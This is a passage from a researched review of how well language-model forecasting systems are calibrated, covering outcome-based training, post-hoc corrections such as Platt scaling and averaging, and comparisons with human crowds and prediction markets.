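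In August 2026, the developer of *Cournot Cold 8B*, a small forecasting model, replaced the model's published scores after finding that the test had supplied each question's actual resolution date instead of its scheduled one. An early resolution date often reveals the outcome.

Newer projects avoid such leaks by training on events that are still undecided. *FutureWorld* (2026) rewards forecasts once the outcomes are known. It also trains the model to search, which most earlier experiments did not do because they supplied the news in advance. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores the model's work against a list of criteria instead of waiting for outcomes. This gives faster feedback, but the reward no longer depends directly on whether the probabilities match what happens.

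### Adding the spread of human forecasts

Dai and colleagues get more information from each question by using human forecasts as well as outcomes. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, published in May 2026, is a separate model with one billion parameters. It takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a new forecast. The original model needs no further training, so the method also works with commercial models such as Claude.

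The calibrator outputs a beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities the event might have. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine its shape, and its mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the new forecast. Outcomes alone can't determine the whole curve. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60% and so predict Yes equally often, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts, so the curve should be narrow when forecasters largely agree. In practice, the calibrator combines five such curves so that it can represent forecasters who fall into opposing groups.

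Individual forecasts aren't available for Polymarket, so disagreement is estimated from the spread of prices over a market's lifetime. That spread measures how much the price moved, which is not quite the same as disagreement between people, and late prices may partly reflect the outcome.

Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on the 1,614 later ones described earlier. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Most of this improvement came from training on outcomes, since a version trained without human forecasts reached a Brier score of 0.128 and an ECE of 0.036. Adding human forecasts slightly improved the Brier score for all four main models, but it lowered the ECE for two and raised it for the other two. Human forecasts therefore seem to help mainly with discrimination. The curve's width is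 also useful, because the calibrator's errors were larger on questions where the curve was wider.

### Does better calibration carry over to other questions?

Dai and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster-8B and the Future-as-Label model. Their study is the best independent check of outcome-based training, although they were comparing both models with their own method. The table includes a second test on 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. All of these tests are backtests.

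| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-Label 32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
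| Qwen3-8B with calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, both trained models were much better calibrated than the originals, which supports the companies' and researchers' own results. Their discrimination improved much less. The Future-as-Label model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the original.

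On Kalshi, however, the Future-as-Label model was worse calibrated than the original, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. Unusual topics probably don't explain this, because Dai and colleagues applied similar topic filters to both sets.

A model trained on resolved outcomes may be miscalibrated on another platform because the base rates differ. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions and learns to forecast 20% for all of them because 20% of its training questions resolved Yes. On similar questions, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. If 45% of the questions on another platform resolve Yes, its ECE there is 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 an untrained model would score by always forecasting 50%.

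Dai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but two of their other results fit it. A simple formula fitted to forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket also worsened Qwen3-32B's calibration on Kalshi, raising its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148. Given only the question and no forecast, the calibrator had a better Brier score on Metaculus and Polymarket than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.140 against 0.146), despite weaker discrimination. Much of the improvement may come from learning how often each kind of question resolves Yes on those platforms. The full calibrator did improve calibration on Kalshi, perhaps because it can adjust forecasts differently for different questions.

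Results also depend on the form of the training questions. Chandak and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely raised its score on open-ended ones, from −0.009 to 0.004 (higher is better). Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised that score to 0.086 but did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 10,000 of each improved forecasts on both types. They trained the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, on about 52,000 open-ended and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

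The finished model was also better calibrated on general knowledge and science questions, which it had not trained on. But its probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, became less consistent. On questions about events up to 2028, violations of this rule increased by 46% on one measure and 37% on another, even though the model's average consistency across ten rules improved.

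## How much can forecasts be improved by adjusting them afterwards?

Most people who use language models for forecasting can't retrain them, but they can adjust the forecasts afterwards. In published tests, averaging or correcting forecasts has typically lowered the Brier score by 0.004 to 0.016, without new information about the events. Similar corrections have made other forecasts worse, mostly when the formula was derived from different questions or designed for a different kind of error.

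### Formulas that correct probabilities

The most common correction is Platt scaling. It uses the same kind of line that described the direction of a model's errors, but applies it to the forecasts:

logit(corrected probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(stated probability).

Forecasters either fit *a* and *b* to questions that have already resolved or fix them in advance. A slope *b* below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, and a slope above 1 extremizes them, moving them toward 0% or 100%. When *a* = 0, the method is also called temperature scaling. The table shows the effect of *b* = √3, or about 1.73.

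| Stated probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability | 50% | 67% | 81% | 95% | 99.4% |

The largest changes, of about 12 points, are near 25% and 75%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency at that level and merges neighboring levels whose frequencies are out of order. For example, if equal numbers of events forecast at 20%, 30% and 40% happen 10%, 35% and 25% of the time, the 20% forecasts become 10%. The other two frequencies are out of order, so the 30% and 40% forecasts both become 30%, the average of 35% and 25%. Because isotonic regression assumes so little, it needs more data than Platt scaling. It can also produce forecasts of exactly 0% if none of the events in the lowest group happened.

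If the corrected forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the improvement in the Brier score equals the average squared change in the forecasts. An improvement of 0.01 therefore means the forecasts typically moved by about 10 percentage points. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

### Averaging repeated forecasts

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, especially if it searches for news each time. For *K* forecasts *p*ₖ with mean *p̄* and outcome *o*,

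(1/*K*) Σ (*p*ₖ − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + (1/*K*) Σ (*p*ₖ − *p̄*)².

The average score of the individual forecasts equals the score of their mean plus their variance. The mean forecast therefore scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, whether or not the event happens, although it can score worse than the best of them. If two forecasts are 60% and 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

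The benefit of adding more forecasts falls off quickly. On average, five forecasts give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%. This fits the results in *AIA Forecaster*, where scores improved sharply from one forecast to five and only modestly from five to 15.

Averaging also helps less when the forecasts already agree. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system called BLF, which keeps a written summary of the evidence and a current probability as it searches. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this summary reduced the standard deviation between runs on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. By the equation above, averaging many runs could improve the Brier score by only about 0.001, compared with about 0.009 without the summary.

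Averaging forecasts does not remove the errors they all share. *CHAIN* reports that averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 lowered the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.231 and the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.152 to 0.149.

Another option is to average the logits and convert the result back into a probability, which usually gives a more extreme forecast. In Murphy's example, four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and defaults to 50%. The ordinary average is 86%, while the logit average is 91%. Logit averaging had only a small and inconsistent advantage in his tests. He also tried pulling forecasts toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but the best amount of pull under cross-validation was zero.

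### The AIA Forecaster

Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, published its AIA Forecaster in November 2025. Ten agents, normally running OpenAI's o3, research each question independently. Each chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for disagreements between the agents, such as different base rates for the same kind of event, and runs more searches to settle them. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts. Finally, it applies Platt scaling to the result, with *b* = √3 and no intercept.

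*AIA Forecaster* tests these steps on 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench.

| Change | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Adding search | 0.1230 → 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 → 0.1140 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 → 0.1125 |
| Adding Platt scaling | 0.1140 → 0.1076 |

Platt scaling seems to help more than averaging and almost as much as search, but this comparison may include the effect of the supervisor. The scaled forecasts score 0.1076, the same as the full system with the supervisor, whereas the plain average without the supervisor scores 0.1140. Either the scaled score includes the supervisor, in which case scaling itself improved the score by about 0.005, or the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts had been scaled.

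The evidence that the supervisor helps is weak. Its gain of 0.0015 is smaller than the difference between two measurements of a single agent's score on these questions (0.1182 and 0.1199). On a separate set of 1,610 forecasts for prediction-market questions, the system scored slightly worse with the supervisor (0.1258) than without it (0.1242). Simpler supervisors did worse than the plain average. One that reasoned over the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best forecast scored 0.1191. The researchers found that language models gave too much weight to outliers. In preliminary tests, Murphy's searching supervisor, modeled on Bridgewater's, also did worse than a simple average.

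The factor √3 comes from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts. Bridgewater's researchers set the factor in advance to avoid fitting the correction to the benchmark, and compared it with several alternatives.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
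| Extremized logit average | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The middle column shows the results when each forecast was corrected with a formula fitted to all the other questions in the benchmark. The last column shows the results when the formula was fitted to the older questions published by Halawi and colleagues instead. Platt scaling fitted to those older questions achieved just over half the improvement of the fixed factor. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, lost the most from the change of questions and barely improved on the uncorrected score of 0.1140.

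### Were the agents too cautious?

An average of several forecasts can need extremizing even when none of them was too cautious. The success of extremizing therefore does not by itself show that language models hedge, although *AIA Forecaster* treats it as evidence that they do.

Suppose two people start from 50%, and each has independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. The average forecast is only 70%. Multiplying its log odds by √3 raises it to 81%, much closer to 84%.

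The ideal extremizing factor depends on how much the evidence overlaps. It is 2 in this example, but it would be 1 if both people had read only the same article, because 70% would already be correct. Ten copies of one model that search the same news share much of their evidence, so averaging may explain only part of the need for extremizing.

ForecastBench takes the median of about eight superforecasters' forecasts per question, and the extremizing factor that most improved these medians was 1.72, close to √3. Preference tuning can't explain why the superforecasters' medians needed extremizing, because superforecasters are human. The best factor for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, which may reflect some hedging by the agents. But the score changes little around the best value, and fitting Platt scaling to the benchmark improved on √3 by only 0.0005, so the difference between 1.72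 and 2.27 is weak evidence of hedging.

The paper's example of hedging is a forecast of 60% when the true probability is about 85%. Correcting it would take a factor of 4.3, far more than even the best-fitting value.

Two examples of the model's reasoning are meant to show hedging directly. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. Its reasoning cited the index's record of rising in about 61% of past months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. The index did rise, but that doesn't make the forecast too cautious. Extremizing would have raised the forecast to 67%, well above the historical rate.

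The other example is more convincing. When asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later, o3 lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against unlikely events. Its estimate of how often the record falls implied a more than 99% chance that he would keep it. However, it also noted that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, and the Paris Olympics fell within that month. Even if 99.4% was correct, forecasting 97% added only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score.

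Leakage can also make forecasts look too cautious. An estimated 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing all results flagged by an automated check changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The check missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a manually reviewed sample, but the small change suggests that leakage was not a major cause of the apparent caution.

A better test of hedging would be to fit the slope to individual forecasts before averaging them. If the slope were still well above 1, the agents themselves would be underconfident. Bridgewater's researchers tried to reduce hedging by changing the prompt, but found this much less reliable than adjusting the forecasts afterwards with a formula.

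### Giving superforecasters the same correction

On the same 498 questions, the full system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median 0.1110. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). On an updated set of 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152 (*p* = 0.09). On the 76 questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters did slightly better, scoring 0.0740 against the system's 0.0753. The system had access to the market price on those questions, and scored 0.085 without it.

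These comparisons favor the system, because it received a correction that the superforecasters did not. Such a correction can change which side scores better. On 177 questions, an earlier system by Phan and colleagues scored 0.0934 after Platt scaling, which beat the Metaculus crowd's unscaled 0.0952 (lower is better). Before scaling, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

*AIA Forecaster* therefore also applies Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts. The system, with its fixed factor of √3, still scored better than the superforecasters did with the factor that gave them their best score. But the superforecasters' rescaled score must be between 0.1076 and 0.1110, so the gap is smaller than the original one, which could already have been due to chance. The significance tests also treat the questions as independent and leave out the variation between runs of the system,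 so they probably understate the uncertainty. The system and the superforecasters seem to have been about equally accurate on these questions. On the harder prediction-market questions, the system did worse than the market price.

### Correcting and capping tournament bots

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. This improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both improvements were statistically significant. If the corrected binary forecasts were well calibrated, the originals were typically off by about 13 percentage points. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the bots were too cautious or too confident, because Platt scaling can correct either error.

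Some developers also cap their bots' forecasts, for example by replacing anything above 98% with 98%. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers from the fall 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners did this. Among the winners, capping correlated with tournament score at 0.48. Of the top 15, 47% capped, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

This doesn't prove that capping caused the higher scores, since careful developers may be more likely to use it. But the log score gives good reason to expect capping to help. Suppose a bot gives a probability of 99.9% on each of a group of questions and is wrong on 2% of them because it misread the question or the news. The table shows its average penalty with and without a cap at 98%.

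| | No cap | Cap at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty | 0.139 | 0.098 |
| Brier score | 0.0200 | 0.0196 |

The cap improves the log score by about 0.04 per question, or four points on Metaculus's scale, but barely improves the Brier score. If the bot were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the cap would instead worsen its log score by about 0.016. Capping also slightly reduces discrimination, because forecasts of 98.5% and 99.9% become identical.

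Extremizing increases the penalty for confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns a forecast of 95% into 99.4%, which raises the log penalty from 3.0 to 5.1 if the event doesn't happen. Bridgewater's researchers judged their corrections by the Brier score, so the same factor could be too risky in a Metaculus tournament, which uses log scoring. BLF limits its agents' forecasts to between 2% and 98%, or 5% and 95% if an agent runs out of time.

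### Different sources need different corrections

A single correction for all questions can miss errors that go in opposite directions. On ForecastBench, 58% of the questions about stock prices resolved Yes, compared with 42% of those drawn from FRED, a database of economic statistics. If a model gave 50% to all of them, correcting its forecasts would take an intercept of +0.32 for the stock questions and −0.32 for the FRED questions. With equal numbers of each, a shared intercept would be zero and correct neither error.

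In April 2026, BLF introduced a version of Platt scaling with a separate intercept for each source. Each intercept is kept small unless the data clearly support a larger one. In Murphy's preliminary results with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 when it was not. Separate intercepts increased these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. At BLF's level of accuracy, one point on the index corresponds to about 0.005 on the Brier score, so the extra benefit of separate intercepts was small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from the correction.

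*CHAIN*, published in September 2026, shows how much worse a badly matched correction can make forecasts. It tests three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 128 questions from each of eight datasets. For four of the datasets, the researchers fitted the corrections to questions from the other four, which came from different sources. The table gives averages over all the models and datasets.

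| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.128 | 0.237 |
| Shrinking toward 50% | 0.117 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.202 | 0.267 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.203 | 0.267 |
| CHAIN | 0.085 | 0.202 |

Shrinking these models' forecasts, by keeping only a fraction of each one's distance from 50%, improved them. The models were therefore overconfident on average, and extremizing their forecasts (moving them further from 50%) would have made them worse.

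Platt scaling differs from temperature scaling only in having an intercept, and the intercept seems to have caused the damage. In the paper's main results for KalshiBench, Platt-scaled forecasts from all three models had the same accuracy, 39.8%. About 40% of KalshiBench questions resolve Yes, so a forecaster who always favored Yes would have about this accuracy. The fitted intercept had evidently pushed every forecast above 50%. On each of the other three datasets from new sources, the three models also had the same accuracy as one another, always below 50%.

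CHAIN is designed to prevent miscalibration while it makes the forecast. It first extracts causal links from documents, such as one event making another more likely, and builds chains of links that lead to the event in question. It gives less weight to older evidence, especially if that evidence is only indirectly connected to the event. It then removes chains that largely repeat others and combines the rest. For example, two independent chains with strengths of 0.4 and 0.5 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but if the second only repeats the first, it adds nothing. Finally, CHAIN mixes this causal estimate with the language model's own forecast, giving the causal estimate a weight of up to 60%, depending on how much evidence it found.

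CHAIN had the best scores in the table, and its ECE of 0.085 is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average on 128 questions. Only part of its advantage comes from calibration. After allowing for chance, the uncorrected forecasts had a typical calibration error of 16.7 points, and removing it completely would have lowered their Brier score by about 0.028, to 0.225. CHAIN reached 0.202, so nearly half of its improvement must have come from better discrimination, which rescaling could not have provided.

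It is less clear that the causal analysis produced the improvement. With DeepSeek-V3, the system found no usable causal chain for 49% of the forecasts and relied entirely on the language model's estimate for those. Randomly shuffling the strengths of the causal links changed the Brier score by only about 0.0002, although reversing their directions worsened it by 0.020. Much of the improvement may come from the relevant documents the system gives the model. The models are also weak by current standards, since their uncorrected forecasts scored slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

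### When a correction does harm

A correction can make forecasts worse if it is based on a wrong assumption about their errors. If events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, extremizing by √3 worsens their expected Brier score by 0.013, about twice the total improvement that Bridgewater reported. The harm is greater for an overconfident model. According to the line fitted earlier, events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at 90% on KalshiBench happened about 68% of the time. Extremizing would turn 90% into 98% and increase the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration on those questions from 0.05 to 0.09.

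Extremizing without an intercept also can't move a forecast to the other side of 50%. Murphy describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. They averaged 57%, but the answer was No. One run gave only 28%, after considering that the site used static map images that someone would have to edit by hand. Extremizing the average would have raised it to 62%, whereas further research into the maps might have lowered it.

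Corrections also become outdated. A new version of a model may make different errors, as the contrast between Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests, and a new set of questions may have a different base rate. The formula that Dai and colleagues fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket forecasts, for example, made forecasts worse on Kalshi. Refitting on recent questions of the same kind helps, but the sample has to be large enough. With 300 questions, the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 had a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect strong overconfidence but not to distinguish a slope of 0.9 from 1. Changing the number of forecasts in an average can also require a new correction. In the example of the two people with independent evidence, the average of their forecasts needs a factor of 2, but each person's own forecast needs no correction.

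## How do models compare with human crowds and prediction markets?

In most tests so far, language models have had worse Brier scores than large forecasting crowds and busy prediction markets. Combining a model's forecasts with the crowd's or the market's often gives a slightly better score than either alone, but models whose input includes the market price tend to add less. The few studies that compare calibration itself suggest that a model with access to news can be about as well calibrated as a crowd.

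### How well calibrated are crowds and markets?

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus staff checked it on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, where it had a Brier score of 0.207. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities scored worse nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration. But a sample of 64 questions could easily miss errors of ten percentage points.

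Metaculus also had a second version, which gave more weight to users with good records and extremized the result. It scored 0.182 on the same questions. On numeric questions, its log scores were worse than the community prediction's. The community had been overconfident on some of these questions, and extremizing made the error worse.

Prediction markets provide far more data. The best-known error in their prices is the favorite–longshot bias, a form of underconfidence in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents, which implies a chance below 10%, lost 19 cents per dollar. The 95% interval is wide, from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents.

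These outcomes happened only 0.23 percentage points less often than the prices implied, even though the loss was 19%. Together, the two figures imply an average price of about 1.2 cents for outcomes that happened just under 1% of the time. Contracts that cost 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 points more often than their prices implied. Both errors would be too small to see on an ordinary calibration curve.

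The bias also depends on the market and on how researchers average the results. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it clearly in politics and crypto but not in sports. When they gave every market equal weight, unlikely outcomes happened slightly more often than their prices implied. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites both a study of 300,000 contracts that found the bias on Kalshi and evidence of the opposite bias in baseball and hockey betting.

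*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* finds that traders overprice unlikely temperatures well in advance, then overprice the favorites by a much larger amount in the last 12 hours. Simple recalibration produced no statistically significant improvement. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket also varies with the topic, the time left and the size of trades. Market prices are therefore a strong but imperfectly calibrated benchmark.

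### The first claims to match the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (February 2024), Halawi and colleagues tested their GPT-4-based system on 914 questions from five platforms. They compared its forecasts with the crowd's as of up to five dates per question, giving the system only news from before each date. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for GPT-4 without news.

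The paper also reports that the system beat the crowd when three conditions held: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was early in its open period, and there were at least five relevant articles. Halawi and colleagues had found these conditions using separate questions. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Both scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, because the first condition excludes every forecast where the crowd was confident.

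In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 models with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions from a live tournament, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The outcomes were still unknown, so the models could not have learned them in training. But a test on 31 questions can easily miss a real difference.

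FutureSearch's *contra papers claiming superhuman ai forecasting*, from September 2024, criticizes the equivalence test used by Schoenegger and colleagues, which treated two crowds as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so someone who always said 50%, and therefore scored 0.25, would have counted as its equal. Nine of the 12 models had no access to news. FutureSearch thought much more highly of the paper by Halawi and colleagues, but objected to its description of the system as near human level. The system's score was 0.03 worse than the human crowd's, and the paper itself called 0.02 a large margin.

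*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a short report by Phan and colleagues, made the boldest claim the same month. Their system used two GPT-4o prompts and a basic news search. In a backtest on 177 questions, its Brier score was 0.0018 better than the Metaculus crowd's, but only after the researchers had rescaled the system's forecasts without rescaling the crowd's, as described earlier.

The final difference was also tiny, totaling 0.32 in squared error over all 177 questions. Changing one forecast from 70% to 90% for an event that didn't happen would have eliminated it. FutureSearch notes that Halawi could not reproduce the result on other questions, and that information from after the forecast dates had contaminated the test.

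FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. It withdrew one criticism of Phan and colleagues after readers pointed out that it had misread the method. One reader objected that the crowd is an unfairly high standard for "superhuman" forecasting because the crowd beats almost every individual. FutureSearch replied that a few people do about as well as the crowd, and that the comparison came from the papers themselves.

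Another reader suggested that part of the Metaculus crowd's advantage comes from being up to date, since the crowd forecast gives more weight to recent predictions. A fair comparison therefore needs forecasts made at the same time. According to FutureSearch, a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues instead compared market prices from April 15 with model forecasts made later.

### Recent comparisons with market prices

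In *AIA Forecaster*, Bridgewater's researchers built a harder test, MarketLiquid, from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and AI. Each market was open for at least a week and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. They used five forecast dates per market, which gave 1,610 questions. The market price did best, with a Brier score of 0.1106, compared with 0.1258 for their multi-agent system and 0.1324 for OpenAI's o3. In a separate live test, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to show which was more accurate.

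Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared four open-weight language models, which had no access to news, with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The existing forecasts came from markets, crowds and, for some economic and other data, statistical models. The best language model scored 0.095, against 0.076 for the existing forecasts after recalibration.

In both studies, a mix of the two forecasts did better than either alone, as it had for Halawi and colleagues.

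| Study | Market or crowd | Model | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.146 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, MarketLiquid | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.073 |

A less accurate forecast can improve a better one if the two make different errors. Let *m* be the market price, *f* the model's forecast and *w* the weight on the model, and let *D* be the average of (*f* − *m*)². The score of the mix is

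Brier(mix) = (1 − *w*) Brier(*m*) + *w* Brier(*f*) − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

A small weight on the model therefore helps whenever *D* is larger than the gap between the two Brier scores. On MarketLiquid, the best mix gave the system a weight of about one third. The mix's Brier score of 0.106 implies that *D* was about 0.043, compared with a gap of 0.015 between the system's and the market's scores. With that value of *D*, the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points.

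Mixing a model's forecasts with market prices can improve on the prices alone even if the model adds no information. Suppose a market gives a 90% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. Mixing its price with a constant forecast of 50%, with a quarter of the weight on the constant, gives 80%. To rule this out, researchers need to recalibrate the price first, as Tiwari and colleagues did. Their gain of 3.35% over the recalibrated forecasts still overstates the models' contribution somewhat, because the mix used different weights for each source of questions and the recalibration apparently did not. With one set of weights for all sources, the gain was 1.9%.

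The models helped least where the existing forecast drew on the most people. Their total weight in the mix was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the Brier score improved by only 0.0004, which could easily be chance. In a later test on 1,173 questions, the average improvement was 0.0023, but its 95% interval included zero.

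Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a much larger gap between models and a market. Without news, 15 models' Brier scores on 208 Manifold questions averaged 1.95 times the market's. Douven tried to match the models' and the market's information by using the market price on each model's training cutoff date. This often fails for newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 156 questions had resolved by its August 2025 cutoff. The matched price for those questions was the closing price, so the test compared the model's memory with a price that was already close to the answer.

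### Calibration or only accuracy?

The Brier scores above don't show whether the markets and crowds did better through better calibration or better discrimination. Halawi and colleagues also plotted calibration curves, and both the crowd's and their system's were close to the diagonal, apart from the system's slight underconfidence described earlier. The crowd's better Brier score therefore probably comes mostly from better discrimination.

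The reported calibration errors are 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd, but forecasts that typically differed from observed frequencies by about 40 percentage points could not have produced the published calibration curves. The figures are close to the square roots of the two Brier scores (0.42 and 0.39), so they probably measure total forecast error instead of calibration error.

On Prophet Arena, o3's expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half the market price's, but their Brier scores were almost the same. The price therefore seems to have had better discrimination, which offset its worse calibration. Because o3 saw the price, this doesn't show that o3 would be better calibrated than the market without seeing the price.

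Without news, models can do badly on both measures. Douven averaged the forecasts of all 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the event that happened had the higher average forecast only 49.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. The Brier score was 0.313, worse than the 0.249 from always forecasting the base rate of 47%. Miscalibration therefore accounts for at least 0.064 of the score, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

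### Why copying the price works

A model that copies the market price gets the market's Brier score without any forecasting ability. If it adjusts that price in its forecast without real information, its score gets worse. A weak forecaster who sees the price therefore does best by copying it.

*AIA Forecaster* tests how adding the market price to a model's input affects its forecasts on 76 ForecastBench market questions. Without search, adding the price improved the model's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103, but the price alone scored 0.096. Given both search and the price, the system scored 0.075, which was better than the market.

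If all the models answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each model's score leaves their ranking unchanged, so it does not expose copying of the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) gives an example from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. Of the 130 entries, 14 of the top 15 had received the price in their prompt. The winner, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100, while the price alone scored 0.069.

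Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries, including the superforecasters' median, against the market in August 2026. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median were significantly better. About two such results would be expected by chance in this many tests, although other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

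Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price ten days later, on the day forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. A model that copied the earlier price perfectly would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the later price and could count as significantly worse. Results are still poor in a fairer comparison that Dominus also gives, where 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a copy of the earlier price would.

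### Testing for added information

Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, tested for added information directly. They first fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added the model's forecast:

logit(chance of Yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(price) + *c* × logit(forecast).

The improvement in the average log score measures how much the forecast adds to the market price. An exact copy of the price adds nothing, even if its Brier score is good. The test does not measure calibration, because the fitted formula corrects forecasts that are too high, too low or too extreme.

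Even a useless forecast improves the fit by chance, by about 1/(2*N*) on average for *N* questions, so Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount. After this correction, the models added an average of 0.001 to the log score over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with no sign of improvement in newer models. The 23 superforecasters with enough answers added 0.09, but only one round had human forecasts.

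Suppose the market price is 50%. Information that justifies a forecast of 52% improves the expected log score by about 0.001. An improvement of 0.09 requires information that justifies a forecast of about 71%.

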